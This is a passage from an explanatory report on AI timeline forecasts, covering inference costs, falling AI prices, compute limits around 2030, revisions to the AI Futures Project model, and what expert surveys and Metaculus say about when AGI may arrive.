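| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (olympiad practice) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first benchmark, the longer answers used about 30 times as many tokens. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited longer reasoning with only about half of the improvement. Ord points out in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that they had compared the base model with a "no-thinking" version of the reasoning model, which still wrote about twice as much. His correction is convincing for these two models, but it is little help in explaining the difference between one reasoning model and the next, which matters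 more for a forecast. Ord himself called for that comparison.

In December, Ord tried to extend the argument to agents by analysing their hourly costs. Models with longer time horizons seemed to cost more per hour of human work, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon. He compared the METR trend to Formula One, which shows what is possible but not what is practical. If he was right, AI would be able to do a job some time before anyone could afford to use it for that job.

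Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that spending per task can rise either because the tasks are larger or because the model uses more compute for the same amount of work. If one model does one-hour tasks for $4 and its successor does ten-hour tasks for $40, AI costs the same as before relative to a person, who would also take ten times as long. If the ten-hour tasks cost $400 instead, the successor has reached its longer horizon by spending ten times as much per hour of human work. That brings its cost closer to a person's, so such increases can be repeated only a limited number of times.

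Redwood illustrated this with invented data and only suspected that most of the progress in 2025 was of the affordable kind. Wiblin reports that a later Redwood analysis of METR's benchmark supported this suspicion. As tasks grew longer, the cost of completing them with AI had stayed at around 3% of the cost of having a person do them. In January, Wiblin had said that letting models use more computation per question might explain more than half of the gains in 2025. In July, he partly withdrew this claim and no longer expected inference costs to be a significant constraint for the next few years.

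This is one analysis of one benchmark, but it compares costs across more of the trend than Ord's chart could. Both findings can be true. The first reasoning models made the same questions much more expensive to answer than ordinary models had, and later models took on larger tasks without costing much more relative to a person. At 3% of the human cost, a company could still spend about 30 times as much on an important problem before a person became the cheaper choice. Spending that much would bring a one-time gain, probably modest for many tasks.

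### Three prices that fall at different rates

Epoch AI also replied to Ord that high prices don't last. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025, but only five million with GPT-5.2 that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimated very roughly that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the upper rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

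Other published estimates of how fast prices fall range from almost no fall to 900-fold a year. They differ mainly because people use "the price of AI" to mean three different things: the price of a token from a model of fixed ability, the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, and the price of completing a task.

The price of reaching a given score can fall even when the price per token rises. The o3 preview scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 by making 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. If a later model got the same score with a single attempt of the same length but charged twice as much per token, the score would cost about 1/500 as much. The starting price also depends on the target score, since the preview used about 172 times as much computation to score 87.5% as to score 75.7%.

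People give better models harder work, so neither figure gives the price of finishing a piece of work today. The latest ability can stay expensive while older ones become very cheap. ARC-AGI-1 puzzles have stayed the same size, but running GPT-6 Astra on the newer ARC-AGI-3 cost at least $19,000.

The largest estimates of price declines come from tracking the cheapest model that meets a fairly low standard of performance. *Burning the Bridge* (2026) cites a fall from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens for GPT-3.5-level performance between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Louis Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study of posted prices, compares the main estimates and adds new ones.

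| What stays fixed | Estimated yearly fall in price | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Ability, for the cheapest token | 9- to 900-fold, depending on the standard | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| Ability, for tokens across the market | about 1.7-fold | Zhu |
| A benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 |
| A completed task | about 13-fold since 2023 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| A completed task | no fall established | Zhu |

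Zhu's low figure for tokens covers January 2025 to July 2026. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model, so the price of a given model fell by 7% a year. New models are more capable at similar prices, and adjusting for this raises the fall to about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. The adjusted price fell during 2025 but not in the first seven months of 2026. The result also depends on which benchmarks define ability. When Zhu left out six that may have leaked into training data, the fall dropped to about 29% a year, and the uncertainty interval included zero.

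His index differs from the steeper estimates partly because it covers the whole market. But in his data the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability also fell by only 37% to 57% a year, so the choice of period and ability standard must matter too. These are list prices, which leave out discounts and include profit. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, so its costs may well have fallen faster than its prices.

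On completed tasks, Zhu and Epoch AI disagree less than the table suggests. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, taken in the summer of 2026, and applied it to earlier months. His data cover 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's record of the lowest prices. In the November 2026 version of his paper, Zhu accepts that his data cannot test the 13-fold estimate. For now that estimate is more informative, though it covers only benchmark tasks.

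Token prices are a poor guide to what a job will cost. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tested agents on questions about an archive of scanned financial records. Gemini 4 Argon costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, yet an attempt cost $2.45 with Argon and $1.56 with Opus. Argon wrote about twice as much, and far more of its input was billed at full price, while most of Opus's input was billed at the lower rate for cached text. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents' token use varies widely even between attempts at the same programming problem, which makes their costs hard to predict.

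How serious Ord's worry about affordability is depends heavily on how fast prices fall. The GPT-5 worker in the first table costs $480,000 a year. If prices fall tenfold a year, that cost drops to a tenth of an engineer's in about 16 months. At Zhu's rate of 40% a year, the same drop takes almost six years. The faster rate has better support for completed tasks, so high launch prices probably delay the use of a new ability by a year or two.

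### Why growth may slow around 2030

Existing abilities are getting cheaper, but developers have mostly gained new ones by using more computation. Epoch AI judges in *AI in 2030* that the growth in computation can continue until 2030, when the largest models would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It is much harder to see how growth could continue at the same rate after that.

Wiblin puts the industry's investment at about $600 billion in 2026. In the first quarter, spending on data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of American output, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The world's supply of AI computation has been tripling every year, and over the past decade the price of a given amount has fallen by about 30% a year. If both trends continued, spending would have to grow 2.1-fold a year:

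Spending in 2030 = $600 billion × 2.1⁴ ≈ $11.7 trillion

That is more than a tenth of the world economy. The estimate may be too low, because the price of computation has recently stopped falling. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50%. If prices stayed level, spending would have to reach about $49 trillion.

Manufacturing is another limit. Wiblin says the number of machines able to print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. AI has grown much faster, partly by using chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones, computers and games consoles, but by 2030 it will use so much of the supply that little will be left to divert. The leading developers can also use more of the existing AI chips, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computation in 2025, but this would give them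 a one-time increase of at most three- to fivefold.

By Ord's estimates, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. Starting from Grok 4, that training run would use as much electricity as the world generates in five years. A better training method would need less, but the estimate shows why developers can't rely on reinforcement learning alone for another improvement of that size.

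If abilities depend on computation, slower growth in computation means a lower chance of AGI each year. Suppose that every tenfold increase in effective computation has a 10% chance of producing AGI. Suppose also that effective computation grows twelvefold a year from the start of 2027, as in Todd's estimate for pretraining. In one case this growth continues indefinitely, and in the other it slows to threefold a year after 2030.

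| | Growth continues | Growth slows after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | 37% | 37% |
| Chance in each later year, if it has not arrived | 11% | 5% |
| Year by which the chance reaches 50% | 2033 | 2035 |
| Year by which the chance reaches 90% | 2047 | 2067 |

In this invented example, the slowdown delays the median by less than three years but delays the date by which AGI is 90% likely by 20 years. Many forecasts of this kind show the same pattern, so someone can think AGI quite likely by 2030 and still give a substantial chance that it is decades away.

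The argument makes a strong case about computation but a less certain one about AGI. Better algorithms could make up for some of the lost growth, especially if AI does much of the research, but testing them also takes computation.

Ord expects the slowdown sooner. In a 2026 online discussion of his essays, he predicted "appreciable slowing" from 2027 onwards. He did not expect it in 2026, partly because a lot of new computing capacity was arriving. He also thought METR's horizons might keep rising despite a slowdown, because the tests take little account of cost. One response in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* is that the value of AI's work may be growing as fast as its cost. A task that takes a person twice as long may be worth more than twice as much to automate. If so, companies could afford to spend more per hour of human work than they do now.

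Revenue has so far supported that response. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700% in the first half of 2026, and Wiblin saw no slowdown in the Epoch Capabilities Index by July. Neither fact contradicts a forecast that starts in 2027. A fair test would be whether time horizons keep growing at the 2026 pace while AI's cost stays near 3% of the human cost. If horizons grow only because that percentage is rising, Ord is right about the cause, and early companies can increase spending about 30-fold before people become cheaper.

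## December 2025 to August 2026: how one forecasting model moved later, then earlier

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a model that forecasts AI timelines by combining chips, better algorithms and AI's help with research, which all affect one another. It replaced the models behind *AI 2027*. Its authors warn that data support only some of its settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses. With Lifland's settings, the new model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, three to five years later than the old models had. By April 2026, the authors' forecasts were moving earlier again.

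### From a time horizon to a date

Like Cotra's forecast, the model measures progress in effective computation, or effective compute. But where Cotra worked out the amount needed from the brain, the AI Futures Project estimates how much an Automated Coder would need from METR's time horizons:

1. The forecaster estimates how fast horizons and effective compute are growing now, which gives the increase in effective compute behind each doubling of the horizon.
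2. The forecaster chooses the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
3. The forecaster decides whether later doublings will take less effective compute than earlier ones.
4. The model projects effective compute forward and finds the date when it reaches the required level.

Suppose that in January 2026 the 80% horizon is half an hour and doubles every 5.5 months, while effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Each doubling then takes about 3.2 times as much effective compute. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of three working years, or 6,000 hours, that horizon is 13.6 doublings away.

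| Growth of the horizon | Increase in effective compute needed | Date at the present pace |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling is equally hard | 8 million-fold | early 2032 |
| Each doubling is 10% easier than the last | 7,600-fold | mid-2029 |

A simple extrapolation of horizons would give the same dates, but converting horizons into effective compute lets the model vary the pace of growth. Growth slows if companies run short of chips, money or staff, and speeds up as AI takes over more of the coding.

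The authors favour doublings that get easier because they expect AI eventually to outperform people at coding tasks of any length. Its horizon would then be infinite, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, assuming equally hard doublings moved the forecast for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034.

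The model's next stage, after AI has automated coding, covers research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. Faster coding helps researchers run experiments, but progress is still limited by their taste and by the supply of chips. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher. AI then does all the research, and the model estimates whether progress keeps accelerating.

The answer depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last under Lifland's median settings. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get shorter instead. Even if they get longer, more chips can still bring AI to superintelligence, and Lifland gave a 60% chance that this would happen within three years of an Automated Coder.

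### Why the new dates were later

The old horizon-based model, at its median settings and with accelerating horizons, had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder. The authors divide the five-year difference as follows:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of its settings, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it has fully automated coding | 2 years |
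| Slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Allowing for the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast indefinitely. This left out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The model had also overestimated how much AI would help on the way to full automation, partly because of the coding mistake that the authors had already acknowledged. Only about seven months of the delay came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than they had expected, so the delay was mainly due to corrections to the model.

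The authors' own forecasts moved less than the model's, because they had never fully trusted the old model. Lifland, for example, had already chosen a later date than the old model gave.

Some press coverage nevertheless claimed that the group had moved its AGI forecast from 2027 to 2034. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the errors behind such reports. Journalists had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the new model's result at median settings, and had treated Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's opinion. The claim also confused different milestones, because the scenario has AI automating coding and then going far beyond it during 2027, while the December model gives separate dates for coding, AGI and superintelligence.

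These are the two authors' actual medians for AGI, which they define as TED-AI. The last row applies the shift of about 1.5 years that they reported in April 2026.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
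| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median moved two to three years later between April 2025 and January 2026, not seven. Lifland's moved about four years later, partly because METR found that AI had slowed experienced programmers down. The headline date was close to Lifland's new median, but his median had never been 2027.

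### Whether the model is too complicated

Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original time-horizon study, thought the model depended too heavily on one parameter, which controls how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he notes that this parameter, one of 33, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine its value.

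Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and uses no time horizons. It estimates directly what share of AI research AI can do:

Share automated = σ(*v* × (log *E* − log *E*₅₀))

*E* is effective compute, *E*₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half the work, and *v* measures how quickly further progress leads to more automation. σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's horizon curve. People do whatever AI cannot, so with the same labour they get twice as much done if AI does half the work, and 100 times as much if it does 99%.

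Kwa guessed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the work in January 2026. He also guessed that going from 50% to 73% would take 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute, which was then growing about 13-fold a year. If growth stays constant, the middle of each range gives 99% automation in about 5.7 years, or autumn 2031. His simulations, which let growth change, gave a median date of 2032.

This is useful evidence that a date in the early 2030s doesn't require accelerating horizons. But Kwa took his values from other timeline models and from asking colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation. He doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier years, since AI automated so little research before 2025.

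### The revision of April 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The new data were METR's revised task suite and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the fast trend that began in 2024. In response, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

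Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Both figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured how long a horizon full automation requires.

Lifland later explained on the AI Futures Project's blog how much each assumption separates him from Kokotajlo. The first two rows below are cumulative.

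| Assumption | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Effect of putting Lifland's value into Kokotajlo's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time of the horizon | 4 months | 4.5 months | Automated Coder moves from June to October 2028 |
| 80% horizon an Automated Coder needs | 1 year | 125 years | Automated Coder moves from October 2028 to December 2029 |
| Rate at which AI's research taste improves, on the model's scale | 3.0 | 2.1 | Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence grows from 1 year to 1.75 |

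These figures also give a rough estimate of how much each change contributed to Kokotajlo's revision. If shortening the doubling time by half a month moves the forecast four months earlier, shortening it by a month and a half moves it about a year earlier. Raising the required horizon from one year to 125 years takes seven doublings and moves the forecast 14 months later, so lowering it from three years to one should move the forecast about three months earlier. Most of his shift of roughly a year and a half therefore came from the faster trend. Lifland's forecast moved about as far without a reported change in his required horizon.

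Much of the disagreement over the 125-year requirement is about how to count the length of a coding task. If 250 engineers build a system together in six months, the task can be counted as either six months or 125 years of work. Lifland also thinks that replacing a company's programmers requires more reliability than Kokotajlo thinks it does. Their forecasts differ much less than their requirements do, because in the model the last doublings go by quickly.

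One reader objected that nobody could tell when the milestone had been reached, because no company will actually have to choose between dismissing all its programmers and giving up AI. The group acknowledged this weakness but said every alternative it had considered seemed worse.

### Coding agents and company revenue

Programmers' opinions of AI had changed even faster than the benchmarks. In October 2025 Karpathy called agents "slop", but in December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin credits Claude Opus 4.5, which tens of thousands of programmers tried that month through Claude Code. For the first time, many could leave an agent alone with a substantial project. He knows of no progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles that would explain this. More training had made each step reliable enough for long chains of steps to succeed.

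Claude Code reached annualised revenue of $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release. Anthropic's total annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May, after growing for five and a half months at a pace that would multiply it 85-fold in a year. That pace is a poor basis for extrapolation, because if it continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the output of the world economy in early 2028.

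Still, Kokotajlo had written in December that fourfold revenue growth in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and twofold growth evidence for longer ones. Growth at OpenAI and Anthropic in the first half of the year was well above fourfold. Because he had named the test in advance, the result deserves more weight than an explanation invented afterwards. The growth shows that AI had become much more useful, but not that it was close to working without people.

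### Greenblatt's easy-to-check tasks

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had been fairly sceptical of the shortest forecasts. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true. In spring 2026 he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

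Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives his reasons. He separates software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check from all others. For such tasks that also needed few new ideas, he estimated that the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years, and a far shorter horizon at 90% reliability. The 50% horizon was about 20 times the models' horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected it to be only four times.

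When a task is easy to check, developers can use the check as a reward in training, and the finished model can use it while it works. The model writes a set of tests, tries something, sees what fails and tries again, so a bad early decision seldom ruins the project. Greenblatt thinks this second use matters more. If only the developers can check a task, it is still good for training, but the model can't notice its own mistakes.

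Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that would each take people between 3 and 30 years of work. After an hour or two of instructions from him, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of that work, though the code was poor. On a difficult AI research task, they made a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. They had trouble finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Greenblatt did not identify the projects, so other researchers cannot check these estimates.

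Greenblatt thinks horizons on easy-to-check tasks are already growing faster than exponentially, because an agent that can always recover from its mistakes has no natural limit on the length of task it can complete. This supports the AI Futures Project's choice of curve, which Kwa criticised, for those tasks, but it is weak evidence about the rest of AI research, where checking an idea often takes an expensive training run. Greenblatt also found that judgement was improving considerably more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks, so he still thought full automation by the end of 2028 was unlikely.

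### Uplift and revenue as inputs

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to time horizons. The one it prefers is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In its simplest version, the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate:

Months needed = doubling time × log₂((uplift of an Automated Coder − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

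Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Here are the dates for other values, counting from August 2026:

| Present uplift | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | March 2029 | spring 2030 | January 2034 |
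| 1.4x | spring 2028 | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 | early 2030 |
| 4x | May 2027 | September 2027 | November 2028 |

Unlike the required horizon, the required uplift has a fairly clear meaning, and an error in it changes the forecast less. If the required uplift were 40x instead of 20x, the date would move by only about five months. Current uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x, from METR's follow-up trial, as roughly a lower bound, and also considered the 4x figure from Anthropic's survey of its staff.

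The doubling time is even less certain. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain (the amount above 1x) doubled about 3.6 times. But the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, and the later one is an average across a different group. Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of 3.5 months after allowing for Claude Mythos Preview being unusually far ahead of the trend, then chose 5 months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought progress was slower.

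He argues that exaggeration by employees would not affect the doubling time unless it had been getting worse. That is true if they overstate the gain over working without AI by a constant proportion, but not if they overstate their total speed with AI that way. If every answer were twice the true speed, the real figures would be 0.6x and 2x. AI would then have gone from slowing employees down to speeding them up, and a gain that starts below zero has no doubling time.

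A reader raised the more basic objection that AI could make programmers 20 times as productive and still be useless without them, if it could not do some part of the job. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. That seems likely, but how much AI speeds up programmers today is weak evidence of how long it will take to master the last few tasks.

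The other new input is the revenue of the leading AI company. It has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder, then find the corresponding index score. They expect revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. At sixfold, a revenue guess ten times too low would make the date only about 15 months too early. But revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, so it can rise without the models improving.

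All three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the settings for every method. They acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his settings.

Overall, the August forecasts were only slightly earlier than those of April. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was overconfident, so he put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60% rather than the model's 70%. The group also said that its dates now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. Only some of them had assumed this before, so comparisons with their older dates are slightly unreliable.

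### How *AI 2027* compared with events

Another way to forecast is to assume that events will follow the scenario at a steady fraction of its speed, then divide the time remaining in the scenario by that fraction to get a new date. In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the pace of events with the scenario's, using data to the end of 2025.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome | Pace relative to the scenario |
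|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | about a fifth of the predicted gain |
| 80% time horizon | the scenario's central path | slightly ahead of it | 1.04x, or 0.66x against the graph that contained an error |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | reached by October | 0.44x |
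| Speed-up of AI software research | a steady rise from April 2025 | year-end level close to that assumed for April | 0.17x |
| Computing power | continued rapid growth | mostly as predicted, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's | mostly on pace |

The group averaged across categories to get its headline result of 65%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Weighting each prediction equally would have given 75%. An outside assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favorable on SWE-bench, reporting a score of 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. By that figure, the SWE-bench prediction was only slightly too high and a little early.

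In August the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase came from dropping old predictions, including poor ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores. The group also recorded some new misses. China had not merged its AI projects or given them the priority the scenario described for mid-2026, and one survey showed no increase in public attention to AI.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure hid the most important result. *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up its own development, and progress on that measure had been only 17% of the predicted pace. The scenario allows 21 months from April 2025 to an Automated Coder, so the Automated Coder would arrive in summer 2027 at 75% of the predicted pace, in December 2027 at 65%, and in 2035 at 17%.

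Kokotajlo replied that the group had overestimated how much AI was helping in April 2025, before METR published its trial. He thought the uplift had since risen about as steeply as predicted, but from a lower starting point. If that is right, the scenario is about eight months late on this measure and the delay isn't growing. His explanation is plausible and makes 2035 a poor extrapolation, but it also means the group had misjudged the central quantity in its forecast when it published. Its estimates for 2026 still relied heavily on what AI companies' employees said about their own productivity.

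## Surveys, expert panels and their record through 2026

The AI Futures Project's dates depend on the judgement of three forecasters. A large survey reduces the effect of any one person's biases, but most respondents give each question far less thought than those forecasters do, and a small difference in wording can move their answers by decades.

### One survey, two dates

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when every occupation will be fully automatable. Both questions concern feasibility rather than adoption by employers, and assume that science continues without disruption.

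The table gives the year by which the researchers, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each milestone. The figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, and from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the latest survey.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
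| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The two dates in each row should be almost the same. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation. According to Portfolio, the survey's researchers don't know why the difference is so large, though the definitions and wording may explain part of it. Perhaps people picture particular workers, such as surgeons, when asked about "every occupation", but think about "every task" more abstractly. In 2023 the dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart (2027 and 2037), so the wording mattered most for the distant future, which respondents had probably thought about least.

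The answers about mathematics contain a similar contradiction. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, 12 years after machines were supposed to surpass people at every task, including mathematics. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the researchers had expected such a solution in 27 years when asked in 2023, or around 2050. That forecast moved later between the two surveys even though the date for surpassing people at every task moved earlier.

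Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that even for a single question, the date a survey produces depends on how the analyst combines the answers. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a curve to each set of three and then combines the curves, and there are several reasonable ways to do each step. If two of five researchers think a milestone is 90% likely by 2045 and the other three think it is 30% likely, the average is 54%. The combined curve therefore passes 50% before 2045, although three of the five would individually put the 50% point later.

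A journalist could therefore report either 2042 or 2098 from the latest survey and be equally accurate. AI researchers evidently don't have one settled belief about "human-level AI", so neither figure measures it. Changes between surveys are more informative, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept nearly all the earlier questions. Both dates have moved earlier. The date for every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey of 352 researchers. It moved only two years earlier by 2022, then another 17 years earlier over the next two years.

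Some of this movement could come from changes in who replied. For the latest survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six venues in 2023, and about 10% responded. A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, had already objected to the previous survey's 15% response rate, arguing that researchers with little interest in AI's risks may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. It's hard to say which way this would push the dates. The survey probably also includes too few staff from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Those staff tend to expect AGI sooner, so including too few of them would bias the results towards later dates.

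AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them. The researchers answered in the month of the o3 preview, before most of them could have used a strong reasoning model, so the dates 2042 and 2098 reflect their opinions at the start of the period.

### What the expert panel's 2050 means

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has a more recent figure. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events.

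The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

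The "if" makes a considerable difference. To get the overall chance by a given year, we have to multiply by 0.8:

| By the end of | Experts' chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

If we draw a straight line between the neighbouring rows, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is only approximate because it combines the medians of two separate questions, but it is closer than 2050 to what other forecasters mean by a median.

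The panel's date is also later than 2042, the date AI Impacts found for AI doing every task, even though that milestone includes physical work and should be harder to reach. The panel answered 16 months later than the AI Impacts respondents, after much rapid progress, which makes the mismatch worse. The two groups contain different people, and the panel's strict definition may have made its members think harder about what could go wrong.

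A median also doesn't show how much the panel disagrees. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' answers came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. It also found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies.

### Metaculus and the need for a breakthrough

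Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and change their answer at any time. Its main AGI question requires a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems like those used in job interviews. This test is easier than the panel's in most respects, since the AI doesn't have to outperform the best accountants or lawyers. But an AI that could do all office work would still fail if it couldn't assemble the car.

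In 2020 the Metaculus date for AGI was about 50 years away. At the start of 2025 it was July 2031. By late July 2026 it was October 2032 in Metaculus's list of AGI questions, with about 1,900 forecasters. The date moved 15 months later over those 19 months, so the expected wait shortened from about six and a half years to a little over six, and the later date does not show that forecasters had become more pessimistic.

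Other surveys have asked about methods. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published one in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The result contains no date, though it is often quoted as evidence for long timelines. What counts as a "current approach" also changes over time, a problem shared by LeCun's argument about language models. Someone thinking of larger pretraining runs could have answered "unlikely" and still expected reasoning models, or their successors, to produce AGI.

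Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a small October 2026 poll in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about both dates and methods. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. The poll shows that answers to the two questions can differ widely.

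| When will AGI arrive? | Share | Will current methods be enough? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% | Yes | 19.4% |
| Within two years | 24.3% | Possibly | 26.2% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | No, it needs a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |

Two thirds of respondents thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, yet more than half thought it needed a breakthrough. At least 18% must have given both answers. The sample is too small and informal to establish what the field believes, but it does show that a researcher who thinks a breakthrough is necessary may also think it is close.

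### How earlier forecasts turned out

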